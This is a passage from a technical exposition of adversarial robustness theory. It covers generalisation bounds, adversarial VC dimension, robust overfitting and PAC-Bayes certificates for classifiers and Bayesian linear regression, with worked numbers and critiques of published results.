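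This gives a bound on risk when the loss falls linearly from 1 to 0 as the signed score rises from 0 to 1. The loss has slope at most 1, so its complexity is no larger than that of the scores. The attack adds 2ε × (largest ‖w‖₁)/√n to the risk bound. The table gives this increase for ε = 0.05, W = 1 and n = 10,000. The larger dimension in the table is that of an ImageNet photograph.

| Limit on the weights | 20 features | 150,528 features |
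|---|---|---|
| ‖w‖₂ ≤ 1 | 0.0045 | 0.39 |
| ‖w‖₁ ≤ 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

Under the ℓ2 limit, reducing the added amount to 0.01 takes 100 examples per feature, or 2,000 examples in the small case and about 15 million in the large one. The ℓ1 limit avoids this growth by allowing far fewer models. For example, a weight vector with an ℓ2 norm of 1 and weights of equal size on all 150,528 features has an ℓ1 norm of 388.

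With the ℓ2 limit, the ordinary complexity is at most W/√n times the typical length of an input. If a typical pixel has a value of 0.5, that length is 0.5√d, so the ordinary bound also grows with √d. The attack then adds 10% to this bound at any resolution, so the added term's growth with √d does not show that high-resolution images are especially hard to learn robustly. The added term becomes dominant only if the inputs stay the same length while the number of features grows.

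Yin and colleagues created that situation by training linear classifiers on 1,000 MNIST digits in versions with 196, 784 and 3,136 pixels. The gap between robust training error and robust test error grew with the number of pixels. They built the largest version by replacing each pixel of the 784-pixel version with four pixels half as bright, which kept each image's Euclidean norm constant. For a linear model with equal weights on the four copies, an attack of radius ε on the largest version does as much damage as one of radius 2ε on the 784-pixel version. The growing gap agrees with the formula, but this effectively stronger attack would explain it equally well.

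They also found that an ℓ1 penalty on the weights narrowed the gap for both linear models and a four-layer network. A narrower gap does not always mean a lower robust test error, because a penalty can also raise the training error.

### VC dimension when an attacker is present

The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures the capacity of a class of binary classifiers without reference to particular data. A class shatters k inputs if it contains a classifier for each of the 2^k ways to label them. The VC dimension V is the largest number of inputs that the class can shatter. Straight lines in a plane can shatter some sets of three points but no set of four, so V is 3. With d features, linear classifiers have V = d + 1.

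If V is finite, training can bring the risk within t of the best in the class, with probability at least 1 − β, from a number of examples that is at most

n = C × (V × ln(V/t) + ln(1/β)) / t²

where C is the same constant for every class. Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal (2018), in *PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries*, extend this result by merging the attacker with the model. At each input, the merged model returns a label if the original model gives that label throughout the perturbation set. Otherwise it returns a special output that always counts as wrong. The adversarial VC dimension is the largest number of labelled examples on which the merged models can produce every pattern of right and wrong answers. The formula then holds for robust risk with this number in place of V.

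For linear classifiers and any ℓp ball, the adversarial VC dimension is d + 1, the same as without an attack. If the attacker can change some features without limit, the dimension falls by one for each of them, because a useful model has to ignore those features. This is consistent with the √d term found by Yin and colleagues, because the VC dimension of linear classifiers grows with d even without an attack, whereas a norm-based bound can start from a value that does not depend on d.

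An attacker can make other classes much harder to learn. In an example from Cullina and colleagues, the inputs are points with whole-number coordinates, and each model labels a single point positive and all others negative. The VC dimension is 1, because no model labels two points positive. If the attacker can move every coordinate by 1, a model fails on any negative example in the block around its positive point. With d coordinates, one can choose d examples so that, for every subset of them, some block contains exactly that subset. The adversarial VC dimension is therefore at least d.

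### When the learner has to leave the class

The adversarial VC dimension can be infinite even when V is 1. Uniform convergence then fails, but robust learning may still be possible. *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019) proves that a finite V is always enough for robust learning, provided the learner may output a model outside the class. A learner that always outputs a member of the class is called proper.

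Their counterexample for proper learners works roughly as follows. There are 3n balls, placed far apart, and the true label is A in all of them. Each model in the class answers A everywhere except at one secret point in each of n balls. There is a model for every choice of n balls, and no two models share a secret point. If inputs occur only at the centres of 2n balls in which one particular model has no secret points, that model has a robust risk of zero.

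A learner with n training examples receives the centres of at most n balls, and every model labels those centres correctly. It can pick a model whose secret points avoid these balls, but the points must then lie in other balls, and the training data don't show which of those future inputs will come from. Averaged over the possible cases, at least a quarter of future inputs are vulnerable. Montasser and colleagues show that for any proper learner, some case gives a robust risk above 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. By joining such classes for all values of n, they obtain one class with V of at most 1 that no proper learner can learn robustly from any number of examples.

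A majority vote of any three different models solves the problem for a given n, because at most one of the three is wrong at any point, but the vote is not in the class. The general method also builds a vote. It trains robust models on small subsets of the data and combines them until the vote is correct on every permitted shift of every training example. The final vote generalises because a limited number of training examples determines it.

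The guarantee may need a lot of data, because the number of examples grows with V times the dual VC dimension, which is the VC dimension with the roles of models and inputs swapped. The dual dimension can be as large as 2^(V+1) − 1, or 2,047 for V = 10, although for linear classifiers it is only proportional to V. The method also assumes a program that minimises the robust training loss exactly, which nobody has for large networks.

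Voting improves the bound considerably when the attacker has a finite list of k changes. An earlier bound by Attias and colleagues grows as k × ln k, while the one from Montasser and colleagues grows roughly as ln k. The sentence discussed earlier has nearly ten million synonym versions, so its ln k is about 16. It is unclear whether a proper learner could do as well.

### A case where robustness needs more data

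These results cover the worst distribution for each model class. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) instead studies how much data any method needs on one simple distribution. The label y is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The input has d features and equals yθ plus independent Gaussian noise on each feature, where θ is an unknown vector with Euclidean norm √d. The noise has standard deviation σ = c × d^(1/4), where c is a small constant. A typical entry of θ has size 1, so when d is large the noise hides the signal in any single feature, but all the features together identify the label.

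One example is enough for ordinary learning, because the linear classifier with weights w = yx has an error of at most 1% with high probability. Its signed score on a new example is about d, but its weights are mostly noise, so ‖w‖₁ is roughly d × σ. An ℓ∞ attacker can lower the score by ε‖w‖₁, which flips the prediction once ε is larger than about 1/σ. Averaging yx over n examples reduces the noise in the weights by a factor of √n, so the classifier is robust once n exceeds a constant times ε²σ², which is proportional to ε²√d. Schmidt and colleagues prove this for ε up to 1/4.

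They also prove that no learning method can do much better. If n is below a constant times ε²√d/ln d, the expected robust error is at least (1 − 1/d)/2, which is about the error from always giving the same answer. The theorem averages over vectors θ drawn from a normal distribution, so the learner cannot know θ in advance. A classifier with weights w = θ would tolerate these attacks, so the learner fails only because it has too few examples to find a robust classifier. For a fixed ε, a hundredfold increase in d raises the required number of examples about tenfold. The theorem does not specify its constants, so it cannot be used to calculate how many examples a real data set would need.

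How much more data robust learning needs than standard learning depends on the distribution. In a second model, each feature is 1 or −1 and agrees with the class slightly more often than not. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust, but rounding each feature to the nearer of 1 and −1 removes any shift smaller than 1. One example is then enough for robust learning, as it is for standard learning. MNIST pixels are mostly black or white, and adding a rounding step reduced the amount of data needed for robust training, so good robustness results on MNIST are weak evidence that similar results are possible on colour photographs.

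A robust error requires either a wrong prediction on the original input or a prediction that changes within the perturbation ball, so the robust risk is at most the sum of the probabilities of these two events. Estimating the second probability requires no labels. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019) argues that unlabelled examples can supply most of the data that robust learning needs.

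Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) prove in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* that, for the same two distributions, additional data can at first widen the difference in error on unaltered inputs between robustly trained and ordinary models. This result concerns the ordinary accuracy lost through robust training, so it is compatible with the finding that robustness itself improves with more data.

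### Robust overfitting

In Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, adversarial training fitted the training images almost perfectly but generalised poorly. Yin and colleagues put accuracy under attack at about 96% on the training images and 47% on the test images. Schmidt and colleagues report that a network of this kind still classified about 87% of unaltered test images correctly, so most of the failure was in robustness rather than ordinary accuracy.

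In 2020, Rice and colleagues showed that longer adversarial training can worsen robust performance on the test set even as the robust training loss keeps falling, a pattern now known as robust overfitting. In ordinary training, networks often keep improving on new images after they have fitted the training set. The choice of when to stop therefore matters much more in adversarial training, and the developer needs held-out images to make it.

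Later work narrowed the gap, partly by training on extra or generated images. According to *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), methods published by Gowal and colleagues in 2020 and Rebuffi and colleagues in 2021 reached about 80% robust accuracy on the training set and 60% on the test set. The gap fell from 49 points to 20, but only 13 points of that drop came from higher test accuracy, and the other 16 came from lower training accuracy.

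The BRONet results on CIFAR-10 showed that generated images also help certified networks. This fits the idea that a shortage of data limits robustness, but it does not prove that the Gaussian example applies to photographs. A generative model trained on many images can also add information that the original training set lacked.

### Why the bounds are usually vacuous for networks

A useful bound would predict which networks overfit in this way. Yin and colleagues consider all networks whose layers have spectral norms with a product of at most r. They prove that the complexity of the attacked scores is at least a constant times

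r × (typical input length + ε√d) / √n

An ordinary bound, by contrast, depends on the dimension d only through a logarithm and the lengths of the inputs. As with linear models, those lengths also often grow with √d, so for images of fixed brightness the attack may increase the lower bound only slightly.

Upper bounds are harder to obtain, because the worst shift changes whenever the weights change. Some results therefore use a surrogate loss that is never below the robust loss and is easier to compute. Yin and colleagues derive a bound this way for networks with one hidden layer, and it avoids an explicit power of d if the first layer has a small ℓ1 norm. Surrogate bounds limit the robust risk, which is what a certificate requires, but as *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* points out, they cannot limit the gap between robust training and test performance.

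Xiao, Sun and Luo (2023), in *PAC-Bayesian Spectrally-Normalized Bounds for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, avoid the surrogate with a PAC-Bayes argument. For an ℓ2 attack on a network with m layers of at most u units, the gap between the robust risk and the share of training examples with a robust margin below γ is at most of the order of

√( (B + ε)² × m² × u × ln(mu) × Φ / (γ² × n) )

where B is the largest input length. This leaves out a small term that depends on β. The spectral complexity Φ is the product of the layers' squared spectral norms, multiplied by the sum over layers of the squared Frobenius norm divided by the squared spectral norm. (The squared Frobenius norm is the sum of the squared weights.) Without an attack, the bound is the same except that B replaces B + ε.

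Xiao and colleagues conclude that the extra terms in earlier robust bounds came from the proof technique. They suggest that robust networks may generalise worse because adversarial training leads to weights with a larger Φ. Why it produces such weights remains unexplained.

The bound is vacuous even for an unusually well-behaved network. In a network with seven layers of 1,000 units and orthogonal weight matrices, every spectral norm is 1 and Φ is 7,000. If B + ε = 1, γ = 1, n = 50,000 and the unspecified constant is 1, the bound on the gap is about 246, although no gap can exceed 1. Bringing the bound below 1 would take about 3 billion examples.

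Most of this looseness arises because the bound must hold for every model in the class, including ones that training would never produce. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, similarly notes that uniform convergence bounds can be valid but numerically loose for models that fit their training data exactly. If the class is fixed in advance, its complexity is also the same before and after robust overfitting sets in, so the complexity term can't be used to decide when to stop training. A held-out test set gives a far tighter bound for a finished network.

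### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke's "law of robustness" limits how smooth a model of a given size can be if it fits its training data. They proved that, for a broad family of distributions, a model needs on the order of nd parameters or more to fit noisy labels closely while keeping a Lipschitz constant that does not grow with the data. Fitting the labels without that smoothness takes far fewer parameters. For CIFAR-10, nd is about 154 million, which is more parameters than most of the Lipschitz networks described earlier have. The comparison is only rough, because those networks don't fit all their training images and photographs vary in far fewer ways than their pixel count suggests.

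The law concerns smoothness on the data a model has fitted, and Bubeck and Sellke left its connection to robust performance on new data as an open problem. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, study this connection for models that predict a number, with the squared loss and ℓ2 shifts. Let v be the part of the labels' variance that the inputs cannot explain. No model can have an expected loss below v, and an attack can only raise the loss. On the training data, an L-Lipschitz model's prediction changes by at most Lε under attack. Together these facts give

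robust risk − robust training loss ≥ v − (√(ordinary training loss) + Lε)²

With v = 0.25, an ordinary training loss of 0.04, L = 1 and ε = 0.1, the robust training loss is at most 0.09 and the robust risk is at least 0.25, so the gap between them is at least 0.16. A smooth model that has fitted noise therefore looks robust on its training data but does worse on new data.

More and colleagues then show that the Rademacher complexity of the robust losses is at most eight times that of the L-Lipschitz functions. This complexity must be large enough to allow the gap, so L must grow at least in proportion to n^(1/d), the same rate that Wu and colleagues found without an attacker. When More and colleagues consider only models with small losses, the lower bound on L also depends on the radius ε.

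The connection is real but so far explains little about image classifiers. For CIFAR-10, n^(1/d) is about 1.004, and doubling it would take 2^3072 times as many images. The gap in the formula also comes entirely from noisy labels, so the inequality allows a gap of zero if v is zero. Yet adversarial training overfits badly on CIFAR-10, where most labels are correct.

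## PAC-Bayes certificates for randomised and Bayesian models

Uniform convergence bounds are loose partly because they treat every model in a class alike. PAC-Bayes ("probably approximately correct" Bayesian) bounds add a smaller correction for models that seemed plausible before training. They apply to a distribution over models, and the correction grows with that distribution's distance from one the developer fixed before seeing the data.

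### Building the bound

The distribution fixed in advance is the prior π. The one chosen after seeing the data is the posterior ρ. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart they are:

KL(ρ‖π) = average over models h drawn from ρ of ln( ρ(h) / π(h) )

The divergence of ρ from π is zero if the two distributions are identical, and large if ρ puts much of its weight on models to which π gave little. To make predictions, one can draw a new model from ρ each time or take a vote among the models. The bound limits the average risk of models drawn from ρ.

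The proof starts with a single model. Let R be its risk, r its average loss on the n training examples, and define

ψ(t) = ln E[ exp( t × (R − loss on one example) ) ]

For losses between 0 and 1, ψ(t) is at most t²/8 by Hoeffding's lemma. Because the examples are independent, the expected value of exp(tn(R − r)) is exp(nψ(t)), which is at most exp(nt²/8). The prior does not depend on the data, so the expected value of the prior average of exp(tn(R − r)) is also at most exp(nt²/8). By Markov's inequality, a positive quantity exceeds 1/β times its mean with probability at most β. So, with probability at least 1 − β, the prior average is at most exp(nt²/8)/β.

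The last step moves from the prior to the posterior. For any function f, the average of f under ρ is at most KL(ρ‖π) plus the logarithm of the average of exp(f) under π. Setting f = tn(R − r) and dividing by tn gives

average of R ≤ average of r + (1/t) × [ (KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/β)) / n + t²/8 ]

where both averages are over ρ. This holds for every ρ at once, so the developer can choose ρ with the same data that appear in the bound. The number t has to be fixed in advance, but a slightly different proof removes it:

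average of R ≤ average of r + √( (KL(ρ‖π) + ln(2√n/β)) / (2n) )

Suppose the prior gives equal weight to 1,000 models, n is 1,000 and β is 0.05. A posterior that puts all its weight on the best model has a KL divergence of ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9, and the bound adds 8.4 percentage points to that model's training error. A posterior spread evenly over the best 100 models has a KL divergence of ln 10 ≈ 2.3, and the bound adds 6.9 points. If the best model has a training error of 10% and the best 100 average 11%, the bounds are 18.4% and 17.9%, so the spread-out posterior has the better guarantee. A badly chosen prior increases the KL divergence, but the bound still holds.

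Randomness helps even more with large networks. For a million 32-bit weights and 50,000 examples, counting all possible settings gave a useless correction of about 15. Suppose instead that the prior and posterior are both normal distributions with standard deviation s for each weight, and that training moves each weight's mean by 0.1. The KL divergence is then 1,000,000 × 0.1²/(2s²). With s = 1, it is 5,000 and the correction is 0.22. With s = 0.1, it is 500,000 and the correction is 2.2, which is vacuous. The bound is therefore useful only if the network still classifies well when its weights are very noisy.

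### Putting the robust loss into the bound

The theorem holds for any loss between 0 and 1, including the robust 0-1 loss. With that loss, it bounds the average robust risk of models drawn from ρ against an attacker who sees the drawn model before choosing a shift. The bound also holds for an attacker who must choose before the draw, because that attacker can do no more damage.

The robust risk of a majority vote is at most twice the average robust risk of its members. If the vote is wrong at x + δ, models with at least half the total weight are wrong there, and each of them has a robust loss of 1 at x.

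The training term is hard to compute because it requires the robust loss, or a certifier's upper bound on it, for the models in the posterior. Certifying one network can be slow, and a normal distribution over weights covers infinitely many networks. The three approaches below get around this by weakening the attacker, proving a bound for a single network, or using a model whose robust loss has a formula.

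### Averaging over perturbations

*A PAC-Bayes Analysis of Adversarial Robustness* (Viallard, Vidot and colleagues, 2021) studies weighted votes between two classes under a weaker attacker, which draws perturbations from a distribution that may depend on the example instead of searching for the worst one. The averaged risk is the probability that one random perturbation makes the vote wrong. The averaged-max risk is the probability that at least one of several random perturbations does.

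The averaged risk and the averaged-max risk are both at most the robust risk if all the shifts lie within the perturbation set, and the difference can be large. Suppose that 1% of the random shifts around an image make the vote wrong. The image then contributes 0.01 to the averaged risk and 1 to the robust risk. With 100 draws, it contributes 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63 to the averaged-max risk. If only one shift in a million makes the vote wrong, the image contributes about 0.0001 to the averaged-max risk with 100 draws.

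For the averaged risk, the bound uses a more precise measure of the gap between two error rates a and b:

kl(a‖b) = a × ln(a/b) + (1 − a) × ln((1 − a)/(1 − b))

With probability at least 1 − β, every posterior satisfies

kl(average training loss ‖ average risk) ≤ (KL(ρ‖π) + ln((n + 1)/β)) / n

where both averages are over models and random shifts. If the right-hand side is 0.01 and the training loss is zero, the average risk is at most 1%, whereas the square-root form would allow 7%. Doubling the result gives a bound for the vote. The number of shifts per image does not appear in the formula, because shifts of the same image are not independent of each other. Drawing more of them therefore adds nothing to n.

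Viallard and colleagues tested this on six binary classification tasks, three using MNIST digits and three using clothes from Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of small grey images. The voters were decision trees with smooth branches, so they could be trained with gradients. The researchers used about 7,000 images to train the trees and the prior, another 5,000 to choose the posterior and compute the bound, and about 2,000 to test the result. Training ran for 20 rounds, and they used the 5,000 images to choose among the 20 resulting priors, which is valid if ln(20/β) replaces ln(1/β).

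The random shifts had to come from a distribution fixed before the 5,000 images were used in the calculation. The program therefore attacked the vote defined by the prior, then added small random noise to the resulting shift 100 times. The two attacks were projected gradient descent (PGD) and IFGSM. Both take repeated steps that increase the loss, but IFGSM starts from the unaltered image instead of a random point near it.

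The table gives results for an ℓ2 radius of 1, in percent. "Direct attack" is the error that the ordinary attack caused, without the added noise.

| Digits | Training | Attack | Averaged error | Bound on averaged risk | Direct attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 7 | ordinary | PGD | 26.3 | 57.7 | 24.5 |
| 1 and 7 | with noisy PGD | PGD | 2.1 | 6.5 | 2.8 |
| 4 and 9 | ordinary | IFGSM | 15.7 | 38.7 | 44.7 |
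| 4 and 9 | with uniform noise | IFGSM | 12.8 | 31.6 | 44.2 |
| 4 and 9 | with noisy PGD | PGD | 11.1 | 36.0 | 14.8 |

Training against attacks improved both the error and the bound considerably. The 6.5% bound in the second row is useful, although Hoeffding's inequality with a plain test set of 2,000 images would give a tighter bound of about 4.8% on the same averaged risk. The PAC-Bayes bound has the advantage that its 5,000 images were also used to choose the model.

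Viallard and colleagues conclude that their bounds also give non-vacuous guarantees for the worst case, because the error under direct attack stayed below the bound in the results they discuss. Their other results contradict this. For the digits 4 and 9 without adversarial training, the direct attack caused an error of 44.7%, well above the bound of 38.7%. The bound did hold for the averaged error, which was only 15.7%, but it evidently does not limit the robust risk. Even where the error under direct attack stayed below the bound, a stronger attack might have raised it above.

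They also prove that the robust risk exceeds the averaged risk by at most the total variation distance between the distribution of worst-case inputs and the distribution of randomly shifted inputs. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. This result rarely helps in practice, because stored images take only finitely many values, so the worst-case inputs do too, while continuous noise lands on any particular value with probability zero. The distance is then 1, and the upper bound on the robust risk is 1 plus the averaged risk.

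The averaged-max risk is closer to a real attack but harder to bound. On the digits 1 and 7, with noisy PGD in training and testing, the risk was 2.5% and the bound was 14.3%. The bound contains a term for how much the voters disagree about which of the 100 shifts is worst. When the trees voted with scores between −1 and 1 instead of only −1 or 1, that term raised the bound to 139%.

### From a noisy network to a single one

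Xiao and colleagues keep the worst-case attacker and derive their spectral bound for one network with fixed weights w. They use PAC-Bayes only in the proof. The posterior consists of networks with weights w + u, where u is random noise, and the prior is centred on zero. If the noise rarely changes any margin by more than γ/2, a network that classifies an example with a margin above γ usually still classifies it correctly after the noise is added. The average error of the noisy networks then bounds the error of the original network.

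Adding more noise to the weights reduces the KL divergence but changes the margins more, so the proof needs a bound on how much a given amount of noise can change the network's output. Without an attacker, the original and noisy networks receive the same input, and the bound follows from the spectral norms of the layers. An attacker's worst-case input shift depends on the weights, so the proof then has to compare the two networks at different inputs, where their outputs can differ greatly even if the weight noise u is tiny.

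Farnia and colleagues avoided the problem in 2018 by assuming that the size of the loss gradient with respect to the input never falls below some number κ. This keeps the attack's direction from changing abruptly when the weights change slightly. But their bound contains a term proportional to ε/κ, which grows without limit as κ approaches zero. The assumption is also hard to check, and the gradient is often tiny at examples that the network classifies confidently.

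Xiao and colleagues compare the two networks' lowest margins in the ball instead of their outputs at the two worst shifts. Suppose the noise changes the margin at any single input by at most 0.1, and the original network's lowest margin in the ball is 0.5. Where the original network's margin is 0.5, the noisy network's margin is at most 0.6, so its lowest margin is also at most 0.6. The original network's margin is at least 0.5 throughout the ball, so the noisy network's margin is at least 0.4 throughout. The lowest margin therefore changes by at most 0.1, even if the two networks have different worst shifts.

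The rest of the ordinary proof then works without an assumption about gradients. The argument also covers perturbation sets that are not norm balls, if one replaces B + ε (the largest input length plus the radius) with the length of the longest permitted input. It extends to residual networks as well.

Xiao and colleagues report bounds above 10⁹ for VGG networks on CIFAR-10 and note that bounds of this type are also far too large without an attacker. The noise must preserve every margin at every possible input, so it has to be tiny, which makes the KL divergence huge.

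A network that keeps its random weights at prediction time is easier to certify, because only its average loss has to be low. In 2017, Dziugaite and Roy computed non-vacuous bounds on the ordinary loss of such networks. Xiao and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Mustafa and colleagues that gives a non-vacuous bound for networks with random weights whose inputs are under attack.

### A robust posterior for linear regression

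In linear regression, the robust loss has a closed form, so computing it doesn't require a search for the worst shift. *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression* (Sabanayagam, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2025) uses this loss to define a Bayesian posterior that accounts for the attacker.

They assume that the labels follow y = θ*·x plus normal noise with variance σ², where θ* is an unknown weight vector. The prior for the weights θ is normal, with mean zero and variance σ_p² for each weight. The loss is the negative log-likelihood, which is high when the model considers the observed label improbable. Apart from the constant ½ ln(2πσ²), the ordinary loss and the robust loss for ℓ2 shifts are

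ordinary loss = (y − θ·x)² / (2σ²)

robust loss = (|y − θ·x| + ε‖θ‖)² / (2σ²)

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood of the data and rescales the result. The same posterior also solves an optimisation problem, since it minimises the average total loss on the training data plus KL(ρ‖π). Putting the robust loss into this problem gives the robust posterior:

ρ_ε(θ) is proportional to exp(−total robust loss on the training data) × π(θ)

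With ε = 0, this is the ordinary Bayes posterior, which is a normal distribution. With ε above zero, the robust loss contains the product of |y − θ·x| and ‖θ‖, so the posterior is no longer normal and a program has to sample from it with a Monte Carlo method. Sabanayagam and colleagues note that other definitions are also reasonable, and that they chose this one because the loss stays tractable. The definition also extends to related models, such as logistic regression for yes-or-no labels and Poisson regression for counts. In all of them, the worst shift has length ε and points along θ or against it, so a program only needs to try both directions.

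### Tests on seven data sets

Sabanayagam and colleagues compared the two posteriors on seven regression data sets with between 393 and 20,640 examples and 5 to 11 features. They standardised the data and used 70% of each set for training. The attack radius in training and testing was 0.1, which is small and equivalent to moving one feature by a tenth of its standard deviation. The table gives the average test loss (lower is better) over five runs with a prior variance of 1/d.

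| Data set | Bayes, clean | Robust, clean | Bayes, attacked | Robust, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone | 1.1586 | 1.1729 | 1.2539 | 1.2178 |
| Airfoil | 1.1656 | 1.1690 | 1.2194 | 1.2175 |
| Air quality | 0.9665 | 0.9670 | 0.9826 | 0.9792 |
| Auto MPG | 1.0231 | 1.0228 | 1.0552 | 1.0469 |
| California housing | 1.1193 | 1.1267 | 1.1910 | 1.1769 |
| Energy efficiency | 0.9709 | 0.9731 | 0.9996 | 0.9945 |
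| Wine quality | 1.2339 | 1.2322 | 1.2696 | 1.2627 |

The robust posterior had the lower loss under attack on all seven data sets. On Abalone, a data set of shellfish measurements, it reduced the attacked loss by 0.036 but raised the clean loss by 0.014. It also clearly reduced the attacked loss on California housing. On the other five data sets the reductions were below 0.01, and the reduction of 0.002 on airfoil was much smaller than the standard deviation of 0.008 between runs.

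The benefit of the robust posterior depends on the prior. With a narrower prior (variance 1/100), it did slightly worse than the Bayes posterior under attack on airfoil (1.2219 against 1.2183) and on auto MPG (1.0474 against 1.0471). This contradicts the paper's statement that the robust posterior is consistently more robust.

A narrow prior keeps the weights small, which limits what an attacker can do. On Abalone, narrowing the prior from 1/d to 1/100 reduced the Bayes posterior's attacked loss from 1.2539 to 1.2221, almost 90% of the robust posterior's improvement. It raised the clean loss only to 1.1664, less than the robust posterior did. On California housing, the largest data set, the same change helped much less, reducing the attacked loss from 1.1910 to 1.1862, compared with 1.1769 for the robust posterior. This is expected, because a prior has less influence as data accumulate, while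 the robust loss adds a penalty for every example.

### The sub-gamma condition and the four cases

The squared loss has no upper limit, so the bound ψ(t) ≤ t²/8 does not apply. Sabanayagam and colleagues use a theorem by Banerjee and Montúfar that replaces t²/8 with any valid limit on ψ(t). They use a sub-gamma limit:

ψ(t) ≤ s²t² / (2(1 − ct)) for t between 0 and 1/c

Here s² acts like a variance, and c allows for a heavier tail than that of a normal distribution. For the robust loss, they derive

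c = 2σ_p² × (E‖x‖² + ε²) / σ²

s² = (2/t) × (cd − ct + 1 + E‖x‖² × ‖θ*‖² / σ²)

They then set t = 1, which requires c < 1 and therefore a fairly narrow prior. As stated, this condition rules out the certificate for the seven data sets with the prior variance of 1/d. Standardised features have E‖x‖² = d, so σ² would have to exceed 2, but the standardised labels have a total variance of only 1.

With t = 1, the training loss and the KL term sum to 1/n times the quantity that the posterior minimises. Let F₀ be the minimum of this sum under the ordinary loss, and F_ε its minimum under the robust loss. The table lists the certificates for each combination of posterior and test data. Each certificate also includes ln(1/β)/n and the sub-gamma term s²/(2(1 − c)), where c and s² are smaller for clean test data.

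| Posterior | Test data | Terms that depend on the training data | Extra term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes | clean | F₀ | none |
| Bayes | attacked at ε | 2F₀ | dε²σ_p² / (σ² − 2nε²σ_p²) |
| Robust | clean | 2F_ε − F′ | none |
| Robust | attacked at ε | F_ε | none |
| Robust | attacked at a different radius ε′ | 2F_ε | the same, with ε′² − ε² in place of ε² |

F′ is the same kind of minimum for the ordinary loss plus a penalty on large weights. The certificates are simplest when the posterior was fitted to the same loss that they bound. Otherwise the proof includes a step that converts one loss into the other, which introduces a factor of 2.

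The extra term for the Bayes posterior under attack requires 2nε²σ_p² < σ², a condition the theorem omits. For σ² = 1/9, σ_p² = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, the condition fails when n exceeds 555 examples. The term then becomes negative and the derivation no longer holds.

### The certificate for equal radii, term by term

For the robust posterior with the same radius in training and testing, F_ε has no exact formula, again because of the product of |y − θ·x| and ‖θ‖. The proof uses the inequality (a + b)² ≤ 2a² + 2b² to separate the two, after which the calculation involves only normal distributions. Let X be the n × d matrix of training inputs, Y the vector of labels, and I the identity matrix, and define

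k = 1 + 2nε²σ_p²/σ²

U_d = kI + (2σ_p²/σ²) × XᵀX

U_n = kI + (2σ_p²/σ²) × XXᵀ

The average robust risk under the robust posterior is then at most

(1/n) × ln √det(U_d) + (k/(nσ²)) × YᵀU_n⁻¹Y + (1/n) × ln(1/β) + s²/(2(1 − c))

The first term reflects how strongly the data determine the weights. It grows with the number of features but shrinks roughly as (ln n)/n. The second term measures how well a linear model fits the labels. It equals the minimum over θ of the average squared residual plus a ridge penalty, divided by σ². The penalty includes ε²‖θ‖², which does not shrink as n grows. The third term is the usual allowance for an unrepresentative sample.

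The printed theorem divides the second term by k, but the proof in the appendix leads to multiplying it by k. The printed term is therefore too small by a factor of k². With the values above and 10,000 examples, k is 19, so the factor is 361.

The fourth term does not contain n. Sabanayagam and colleagues tested their certificates on artificial data with σ² = 1/9, σ_p² = 0.01, d = 5 and ‖θ*‖² = 0.5. With ε = 0.1 and E‖x‖² = 1, a value the paper does not specify, c is 2 × 0.01 × 1.01 × 9 = 0.1818, and

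s² = 2 × (0.909 − 0.182 + 1 + 4.5) = 12.45

s²/(2(1 − c)) = 12.45/1.636 = 7.61

The next table shows approximate values of all four terms for β = 0.05 and five independent features of equal variance, using the corrected second term.

| n | Weights term | Fit term | Confidence term | Constant term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.04 | 1.18 | 0.03 | 7.61 | 8.9 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 1.06 | 0.003 | 7.61 | 8.7 |
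| 10,000 | 0.002 | 1.04 | 0.0003 | 7.61 | 8.7 |

A hundredfold increase in data improves the total by only about 0.2. The paper plots its certificates for 10 to 10,000 training examples and calls them conservative. With these values, the curve for equal radii stays at or above 7.61 for any number of training examples.

The certificate of 8.7 is too weak to show that the robust posterior is better than a model that ignores its input. A model with all its weights at zero predicts 0 for every input, so no attacker can change its output, and its expected loss is (0.1 + 1/9)/(2/9) = 0.95. The true weights θ* have a robust loss of about 0.69.

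### Where the constant comes from

The proof bounds ψ by dropping the exponential of minus t times the observed loss, a factor that is at most 1. The remaining expression depends only on the expected loss. For a typical random quantity, ψ(t)/t approaches zero as t does, so choosing a smaller t for larger samples would shrink the whole correction. Here s² contains the factor 1/t, which cancels this effect. For the artificial data, ψ(t)/t stays above 6.4 for every permitted t. The constant is also slightly larger than necessary because the stated s² counts one term twice. Correcting this reduces the constant to about 7.1.

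The proof has a more serious problem. The PAC-Bayes derivation needs the prior average of exp(nψ), where each model has its own ψ. A single bound on ψ covers all models when losses lie between 0 and 1, but for the squared loss ψ grows without limit as the weights grow. Sabanayagam and colleagues take the prior average of exp(ψ) for one example and then multiply its logarithm by n, which can give a result that is far too small. If two equally likely models have exp(ψ) equal to 1 and 3, and n is 2, the required average is (1 + 9)/2 = 5, but squaring the average of 1 and 3 gives only 4. For the artificial data with normally distributed features, the required average is infinite once n exceeds about 40.

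The certificate may still hold for the robust posterior, whose actual loss is probably close to 0.7, but the published argument does not prove it.

Even with a repaired proof, users could not compute the certificate from their data alone, because the constant depends on the unknown θ*. They would need a reliable upper bound on the length of θ*, and would have to assume that the labels follow a linear rule with normal noise. The formula is more useful for seeing what affects robust generalisation in this model, such as the lasting penalty on large weights. Sabanayagam and colleagues also cite work in which PAC-Bayes bounds guided training or the choice of settings. A constant does not affect these uses if it is the same for all candidates, but this one changes with the prior variance and ε.

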